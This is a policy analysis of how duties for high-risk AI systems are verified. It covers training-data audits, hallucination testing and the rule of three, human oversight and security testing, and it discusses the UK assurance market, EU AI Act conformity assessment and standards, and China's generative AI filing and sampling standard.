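# Assurance requirements for high-risk AI systems: dataset audits, hallucination controls, human oversight and security testing

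## What assurance means and how a duty is verified

AI assurance is evidence, gathered and checked by a stated method, that an AI system meets a stated requirement. The requirement may come from a statute, a technical standard or a contract. Most requirements fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital, bank or employer. Lawmakers have concentrated on high-risk systems, which under the EU AI Act are those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety components of regulated products.

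Four duties recur in these rules. Providers must keep their training data open to audit, because otherwise a system can learn from unlawful, faulty or unbalanced material and nobody can trace the fault to its source. They must control hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a generative model presents as fact, because users may act on them. Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct, override or stop the system, so that someone has a chance to catch its mistakes before they affect people. Providers must also repeat their security tests, because a system that withstood earlier attacks may be vulnerable to new ones.

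Such a duty is much harder to verify than to write into law. Suppose a statute says that caseworkers must be able to override a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. An inspector could check that the operating manual covers overrides, watch a caseworker use the override button, or slip fifty wrongly flagged claims into the queue and count how many the caseworkers reverse. If they reverse only four, the oversight is close to useless, even though it would pass the first two checks. The likely cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The statute doesn't specify which check to use, so the duty means little until someone has settled who checks it, what they look at, what result counts as a pass and how often they come back.

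### Who can check, and what they can see

In a first-party check, the provider examines its own system. It can see the training data, the model's inner workings and the failed experiments. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and it decides which results to disclose.

In a second-party check, the customer examines what it is buying. Such checks matter because most operators of essential services, such as energy and water, buy their AI rather than build it, as Buckley (2026) points out for the trade body techUK in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. A customer can try the product on its own cases, ask for documents, and refuse to sign, but it rarely sees the training data or the model itself. About 100 regulated firms completed the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*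 (2026), reported that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems the firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. A check that relies on those assurances is in effect the supplier's self-assessment. The survey answers were also self-reported, so even the 24% may be too high.

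The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often badly placed to spot the risks.

In a third-party check, an independent auditor with no stake in the product assesses it, although the firm under audit normally pays. The auditor sees only what the client provides. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes access ranging from full "white box" access, which lets the auditor inspect the system's inner workings, to relevant documents only. An auditor with only documents can confirm that a company has a policy on bias but cannot measure the bias, so two audits with the same title can rest on very different evidence.

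Regulators differ somewhat from these three. Where a statute gives them the power, they can compel a firm to produce what an auditor has to ask for. But they have many firms to watch and usually cannot examine each system before it goes into use. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI harms and that no single body co-ordinates them.

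### Process controls and tests

In the benefits example, reading the manual is a process control, a check that a procedure, document or safeguard exists and that people follow it. Seeding the queue with wrong flags is a test, a measurement of how the data, the model or the whole system performs under stated conditions. A test yields a pass or a fail only if someone has set an acceptance threshold beforehand, such as forty-five reversals out of fifty.

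The most detailed attempt to sort the EU AI Act's demands in this way is *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE). It groups obligations scattered through the Act under eleven headings. Seven are principles of trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission and that are not law. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the principles cover only in part. The researchers divided these headings into 48 narrower requirements. For each requirement, they looked for an authoritative account of how people check it in practice, mostly in international standards, EU data protection law and an audit manual from the professional body ISACA.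 They used research papers where those sources had no such account.

The result is a list of 66 checks. Each is labelled as a control or a test and is assigned one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the processes around it, and the final product.

Under one entry, "manual override", the assessor confirms that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. This is a control, aimed at processes and the final product. Another entry, "red teaming", has the same targets but is a test, in which the assessor checks whether people have deliberately attacked the system to find its weaknesses. Buscemi and colleagues tried the list on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on its vehicles' internal networks. Under manual override, they recorded that engineers and operators can overrule the system's decisions and relabel its data during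 development. Under red teaming, they recorded synthetic attacks on the system.

Each of the four targets can take either kind of check, as these further entries show.

| Target | Example of a control | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The dataset's origin, quality and limitations are on file | A search of the dataset for gaps in who or what it represents |
| Model | Standard documentation (a "model card") exists and stays up to date | A comparison of the model's confidence scores with its actual performance |
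| Processes | The provider runs periodic internal audits and corrects what they find | Deliberate faults in a production-like environment, to see whether the system copes |
| Final product | Users learn clearly that they are dealing with an AI system | Performance and robustness results, set against the intended purpose |

The full list is less balanced than the table, with 53 controls and only 13 tests. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so an assessor could complete them all and still not know whether operators catch errors. Only nine entries concern the model. No entry specifically covers hallucination; the closest are the comparison of confidence with performance and the general check on performance results. None of the 66 entries has an acceptance threshold.

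Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary, and they do not present the list as exhaustive or binding. They are right that controls are valuable, because testing a finished model cannot establish with any certainty where its training data came from, and without logs an investigator may be unable to reconstruct a failure. But controls give only indirect evidence about behaviour, so measuring how often a system goes wrong requires running it and counting the failures.

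### How much a clean test proves

If someone runs the test and counts no failures, the system might never fail, or it might fail so rarely that no failures occurred during the test. A short calculation puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate.

Let p be the true failure rate, the fraction of cases on which the system goes wrong. The chance that it survives one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the highest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced a clean run. By convention, "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%, which gives the equation

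(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, or

p ≈ 3/n, and equally n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

A provider might claim that its customer-service assistant gives a false answer to fewer than one question in 100. If a tester asks it 300 questions and finds no false answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the claim just about stands. (The exact figure is 0.99%.) With only 100 questions and no false answers, the limit would be 3%. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a false answer, so a very low advertised error rate is a reason to ask about sample size.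 One false answer among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would need roughly 475 questions with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

The 95% means that a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 questions at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular assistant is good enough. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

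The rule also depends on assumptions that are easy to break in practice. The trials must be independent, because 300 rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten trials than to 300. The cases must be representative of real use in kind and difficulty. The system tested must be the one customers get, because a model update can make the old result worthless. The judge, whether a person or another AI system, must recognise failures. If the judge catches only half of the false answers, the same clean run supports a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

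A provider that does its own testing can also choose which results to publish. If a system's true failure rate is 1%, a provider that runs ten separate tests of 300 questions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one test with no failures, and could publish only that one. The rule holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and reports every test.

An attacker searches for an input that defeats a system's security, rather than picking inputs at random from ordinary use. A test of 3,000 harmless questions without incident therefore gives almost no information about what a determined attacker could do.

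### What holds independent checking back

Official British findings help explain why independent AI assurance remains weak. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that the UK's AI assurance market contributed just over £1 billion in gross value added in 2024, with more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 employees, but found that specialist third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

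One obstacle is that buyers have little means of telling a good auditor from a bad one. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but when DSIT wrote, no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of them. Technical standards were also unfinished, so it was unclear what standards AI systems or their auditors should meet. Skills are another obstacle, because the work calls for some mixture of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of the sector. Assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and few are of practical use to auditors. Newcomers also have no clear route into the job.

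Limited access to information is another problem for auditors. Firms under audit hold back training data and other material to protect commercial secrets, because an audit matters less to them than shipping the product, or because they do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some fear that sharing too much would weaken their security. Others have never recorded the information in a form they could share. DSIT suggests secure environments in which auditors can examine a system without taking its contents away. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this approach. DSIT also points to a shortage of collaborative research into new ways of testing.

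The department considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work well yet. It chose to start with the people who do the audits, through a consortium to build a profession, a skills framework, an outline of the information auditors need to see, and an £11 million innovation fund.

The Starmer government, which published the plan, ended in 2026, but the work has continued. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the science behind testing. Find a Tender (2026), the government's register of public contracts, lists the centre's contract at £10.5 million before tax, with estimated dates of April 2026 to March 2030. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund. If the money comes out of the fund's £11 million, little is left for anyone else. DSIT had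 planned to open the fund to applicants in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a meeting in late September, still discusses what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The consortium followed in June 2026, led by BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it has an initial term of one year, and its members include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists its tasks for that year, which include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on information access.

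By September techUK still found no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. Two months later Buckley said delivery of the roadmap was "well underway", but called for clearer accountability, more skilled people and a move from one-off assessments to continuous monitoring. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so both accounts come from a participant. Access to information looks like the hardest barrier to remove. The consortium's work is meant to lead to good-practice guidelines for firms that commission audits, but none of its listed tasks would require a firm to show an auditor more than its paperwork.

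## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act gives public authorities a legal right to see a provider's documents and training data, whereas private auditors in Britain depend on what their clients agree to show them. But most high-risk systems can go on sale without anyone outside the company looking at those documents or data. The Act became law in 2024, and an amendment took effect in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

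### Which systems count

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be the product itself or a safety component of it, such as software that stops a machine when a hand comes too close. EU law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

Annex III of the Act lists the eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It specifies particular uses within each area. The uses listed under employment include recruitment, such as software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

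A system on the list is exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs to a common file format would probably be exempt. The exemptions never cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics, so a program that ranks the applicants would have to follow the rules. The provider first decides whether its system is exempt, and an authority can overrule that decision later.

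### A CV-screening tool from design to sale

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows the employer the top twenty. Under Article 9, the company must run a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. It must list the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer picking managers with a score designed for warehouse jobs. It must estimate each risk and remove or reduce it by design where technically feasible. For the risks that remain, it must add safeguards and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Once the tool is in use, the company must feed what it learns from monitoring back into the same process.

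Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the amended text that Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the EU's official database. The Act therefore requires an acceptance threshold, which none of the 66 checks compiled by Buscemi and colleagues has, but it lets the provider choose the number. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider is also the first to make that judgement.

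Before selling the tool, the company must also write technical documentation (Article 11) that shows how the tool meets each requirement, and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The CV tool must record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12). For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act lists the minimum contents of the logs: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. For a CV tool, it gives only the logs' purposes, such as tracing risks and monitoring the tool in use. To find out why the tool rejected someone, an investigator would need at least the model version, the CV as the software read it, the score and the recruiter's decision. A provider could log less than this and still argue that it complied.

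Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics it used. The Act sets no figure, but it requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a provider's choice of metric can make a poor tool look good. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a set of jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects 60 of the suitable applicants and lets through 20 unsuitable ones makes 80 mistakes, so it is 92% accurate even though it rejects 60% of the suitable applicants. Rejecting everyone would be 90% accurate. An employer would learn far more from the share of suitable applicants that the tool rejects, overall and for each group. Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

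Article 14 adds human oversight, and Article 15(5) adds resistance to attack.

The quality management system (Article 17) supports all these requirements through written procedures for the whole company. These are nearly all process controls, and they cover design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and who is responsible for what.

### What Article 10 demands of the data

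Article 10 covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they hold back to measure the result. All three must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. For a system that does not learn from data, such as a filter built from hand-written rules, only the testing data must meet these requirements.

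The relevance of training data can be hard to establish. The obvious data for a CV tool is a company's record of past applicants, but the labels "hired" and "rejected" record recruiters' decisions rather than who would do the job well. Performance reviews are a closer measure, but they exist only for people who got the job. Article 10 doesn't forbid either choice, but it requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so that an auditor has specific assumptions to dispute.

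The data must represent the people on whom the employer will use the tool. It must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the tool will be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. CVs from American software engineers would be a poor basis for hiring nurses in Portugal, where the qualifications, job titles and career paths are different.

The word "sufficiently" matters too, because a dataset can match the population's proportions exactly and still include too few people from a small group. Suppose 1% of suitable applicants mention a disability. A proportionate test set of 2,000 suitable applicants then includes only 20 of them. If the tool wrongly rejects four of the 20, the measured error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the tool wrongly rejects 10% of everyone else, the provider cannot tell whether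 it wrongly rejects disabled applicants slightly less often or more than four times as often. With 400 disabled applicants and 80 wrong rejections, the interval narrows to about 16% to 24%, which is clearly above the 10% rate for everyone else. A careful provider would therefore collect more examples from small groups than their share of the population. Article 10 leaves room for this because a combination of datasets can meet the criteria together.

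"To the best extent possible" applies to errors and completeness. The phrase reads most naturally as a standard of effort, since any large collection of CVs will contain misread dates, duplicates and missing pages. A provider whose data contains some errors can still comply if it shows that it looked for them, measured how common they were and corrected what it reasonably could. The Act sets no maximum error rate. An auditor could estimate the rate by drawing 500 records at random, having someone relabel them and counting the disagreements. The auditor would also need to check where the errors fall, because a 2% error rate that is harmless when the errors are scattered may be serious if most of them come from software that cannot read foreign diplomas.

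Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. For the CV tool, a sensible first step is to check whether past recruiters rejected women more often than men with similar experience. Deleting names and sex from the CVs would not be enough to prevent bias, because a long career break can indicate motherhood and a postcode can indicate ethnicity. The next step is to run the tool on the test set and compare wrong rejections between groups. Testers can also submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and see whether the scores differ.

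Article 10 specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If employers hire from the top twenty and the company retrains the tool on those hires, the tool never gets evidence about the people it wrongly ranked low, so retraining can reinforce an early bias.

Comparing groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Age and sex are fairly easy to record, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and religion. The original Article 10 let providers process such data in exceptional cases, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a.

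The Act does not prescribe a test for bias or set a maximum acceptable gap between groups. A provider's "examination" could be a substantial experiment or a two-page assurance, and the records would let an auditor tell which. Annex IV, which sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, requires a description of where the data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and cleaned. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. For personal data, the provider's data governance must cover the original purpose of collection, which matters if the CVs came from people applying to a different employer.

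An auditor would also want records that the Act does not spell out. The most useful is a record linking each version of the model to the exact version of the dataset it was trained on, because otherwise the documentation may describe data that was not used to train the model on sale. Others are the instructions given to labellers, a log of deleted records, the number of people from each group and country, and every bias test the company ran, including those with bad results.

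### Who checks before the sale

Before selling the tool, the company must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. For a CV tool, the procedure is internal control, set out in Annex VI. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, then verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and can start selling. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

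Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out these assessments. The notified body first assesses the quality management system. It then examines the technical documentation and gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its internal parameters only if all other reasonable means have failed and it makes a reasoned request.

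If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. For Annex III systems, the certificate lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a new assessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically, and the provider needs the body's approval for changes that could affect compliance.

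Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight sensitive areas, including employment, assess their own systems through internal control. In the eighth, biometrics, a company that sells remote face recognition, emotion recognition or software that sorts people by sensitive traits may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Most of the harmonised standards do not exist yet, so biometric providers would need outside assessment if the rules applied today. Many could avoid it once the standards are complete.

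Medical devices go through the assessment that product law already requires, with the AI requirements added. Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer must usually be assessed by a notified body under EU medical device law. A device with low enough risk for its maker to certify it alone does not become high-risk by the product route.

Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment of systems outside product safety, at least at first, because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety. The limit does not imply that they thought CV tools harmless. Britain's DSIT reached a similar view of its own audit market. This reason for limiting outside assessment will weaken as the supply of assessors grows. Under the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new primary legislation.

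### What inspectors can see after the sale

Once the tool is on sale, it comes under a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products in use. Article 74 gives this authority full access, remotely if appropriate, to whatever documentation and training, validation and testing data its task requires. To get the source code, it must show that it needs the code to assess compliance and that tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authority can order the provider to correct the tool or take it off the market.

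The Act sets no schedule for using these powers on a given product. An inspection may follow a complaint or a serious incident, which providers must report. CV tools are unlikely to prompt many complaints or incident reports, because rejected applicants see only their own result and bias shows up only when someone compares many. A tool could be on sale for years before anyone outside the company examines its training data.

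A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider that gives them technical documentation containing a false entry therefore risks a fine even if nobody has proved a fault in the tool.

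### How harmonised standards work

The Act uses terms such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable", which give engineers little technical guidance. Since the 1980s, EU product law has dealt with this problem by setting essential requirements in legislation and leaving the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the standards. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. Each draft goes out for public enquiry and normally to a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

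From that point, a company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the company broke the law. Standards remain voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must make its own case for compliance.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and by early December 2026 it had cited one standard, EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. The standard applies to providers in any sector and sets out how to manage governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle.

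EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17. A provider of CV tools that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements for company procedures, but not with those for representative data or accurate scores. CEN-CENELEC, which publishes the standard, therefore overstates its effect in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* by claiming that "This standard changes everything".

The provider also cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, for which many companies already hold certificates. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The Act addresses harm to people, and the draft European standard on risk likewise excludes risks to organisations.

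| Subject | Document ("prEN" marks a draft) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited; applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Dataset quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
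| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its 21 October 2026 update, described every requested standard except EN 18286 as still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists the drafts on bias and cybersecurity as unfinished. The German dates come from *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft at DIN, the national standards institute.

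For the CV tool, the draft standard on datasets may matter most. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes it as defining metrics and methods to assess representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are close to the terms Article 10 leaves open. A common measurement method would let an auditor compare two providers' claims, even if the standard set no minimum score.

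The risk management draft is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is reasonable, because one standard has to cover both exam-marking software and power grids. However, two sellers of CV-screening tools could follow it faithfully and accept very different rates of wrongful rejection. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission will have to decide whether criteria that each provider writes for itself meet that test.

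### The delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the Commission argued the rules should wait until standards and other support tools were available. CEN and CENELEC had missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means and risk a fine for guessing wrong. Most small companies,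 unlike large ones, can't pay lawyers to help them guess. Biometric firms would have had to wait for assessment by notified bodies that also lacked settled criteria.

However, the delay leaves people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits without the law's protection for another 16 months. Some systems can also stay outside the rules after the delay ends, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027, for example, can remain exempt for as long as its design stays much the same. The later start date lets more systems qualify for this exemption, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay also puts companies that prepared for the original date at a disadvantage, because their competitors have saved the expense.

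The case for waiting for the standards is strongest where they affect how a system can be assessed, as they do for biometric providers choosing between self-assessment and a notified body. It is weaker for a CV-screening tool, because a company can record where its data came from, count the people in each group and measure how often the tool wrongly rejects them without a European standard. Judging by the draft risk standard, the finished standards will probably still leave the central judgement to the provider.

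The new dates may also be tight. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under the measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC appear unable to meet that target, since Germany was still collecting comments on the risk draft in November 2026. The rules will apply on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

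### Private bodies and public law

The delay drew attention to an older criticism that private organisations set the details of a public law in closed meetings. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes.

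The complaint has some legal support. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires access to finished ones. The position on drafts, minutes and membership lists is less clear. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that the 2024 ruling does not cover the drafting stage, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It added that disclosing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in April that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

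On whether industry dominates JTC 21, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weak evidence because its results are on a platform closed to the public, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want identified. The Commission has no official figures because the membership list shows which national institute appointed each expert, not who employs them. It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. This is a fair objection to barring company experts, but a weak reason not to name their employers.

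The Commission supervises the process. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without voting or taking part in the drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the legal requirements, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that does. Because the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a wide range of technical content can meet that requirement.

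The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that finished standards get a meaningful review. But she urged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

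The Commission had not replied publicly by early December, and the Ombudsman cannot compel it to act. Unless the Commission changes its position, the minutes will stay closed to the public while JTC 21 finishes the drafts on datasets and bias.

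## China's sampling checks on training data

Europe's standards on datasets and bias are still drafts, but China has had numerical limits for training data since 1 November 2025. Under its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random from a dataset, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. The standard supports the process for approving chatbots and other generative AI services before they are released to the public in China.

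### Filing before launch

The binding law is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this category includes ordinary chatbots and image generators.

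China's rules cover an AI system based on who uses it, whereas the EU classes a system as high-risk based on its purpose. A CV-screening tool that only employers use would probably fall outside the Chinese rules, while a poem generator open to the public would probably have to file under them.

Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The fullest account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guided companies through it between April and June 2024. A company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials, or contractors working for them, can question the model before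 launch. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but the repeated testing can take a long time.

Scholars have disagreed over whether this is a registration or a licence. "Licence" seems the better word, because the regulator can withhold acceptance until it is satisfied with the model. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

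According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that run on models already filed by someone else had registered with local offices instead. The agency publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

GB/T 45654-2025, available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), supplies the detail that the law lacks. It is formally a recommended standard, so companies have no legal duty to follow it. But its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as its purposes, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way. For this reason, Bit Wise expected the 2024 draft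 to become binding in practice, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

The standard's main text limits bad content in any one data source to 5% and requires at least 90% of the model's answers to be acceptable, but the 4,000-item sample and the 96% pass rate are in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

### The 31 risks

To judge what training data and answers contain, the standard uses a list of 31 risks in five groups.

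| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
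| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content | 20 |

The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the standard covers the safety of users but puts the political security of the regime first. The minimum numbers of questions and keywords support that reading. Providers must keep a list of at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds that the country's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security and do little about catastrophic risks.

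Only the last group deals directly with inaccuracy, and it applies mainly to services such as medical information, counselling and finance. The checks on training data exclude this group. They look for "illegal and unhealthy information", which the standard defines by the first 29 risks. A dataset full of outdated medical textbooks could pass unless an assessor decided that the contents were "false and harmful". The checks also don't test whether the data represents the people who will use the system, which Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

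### The dataset audit

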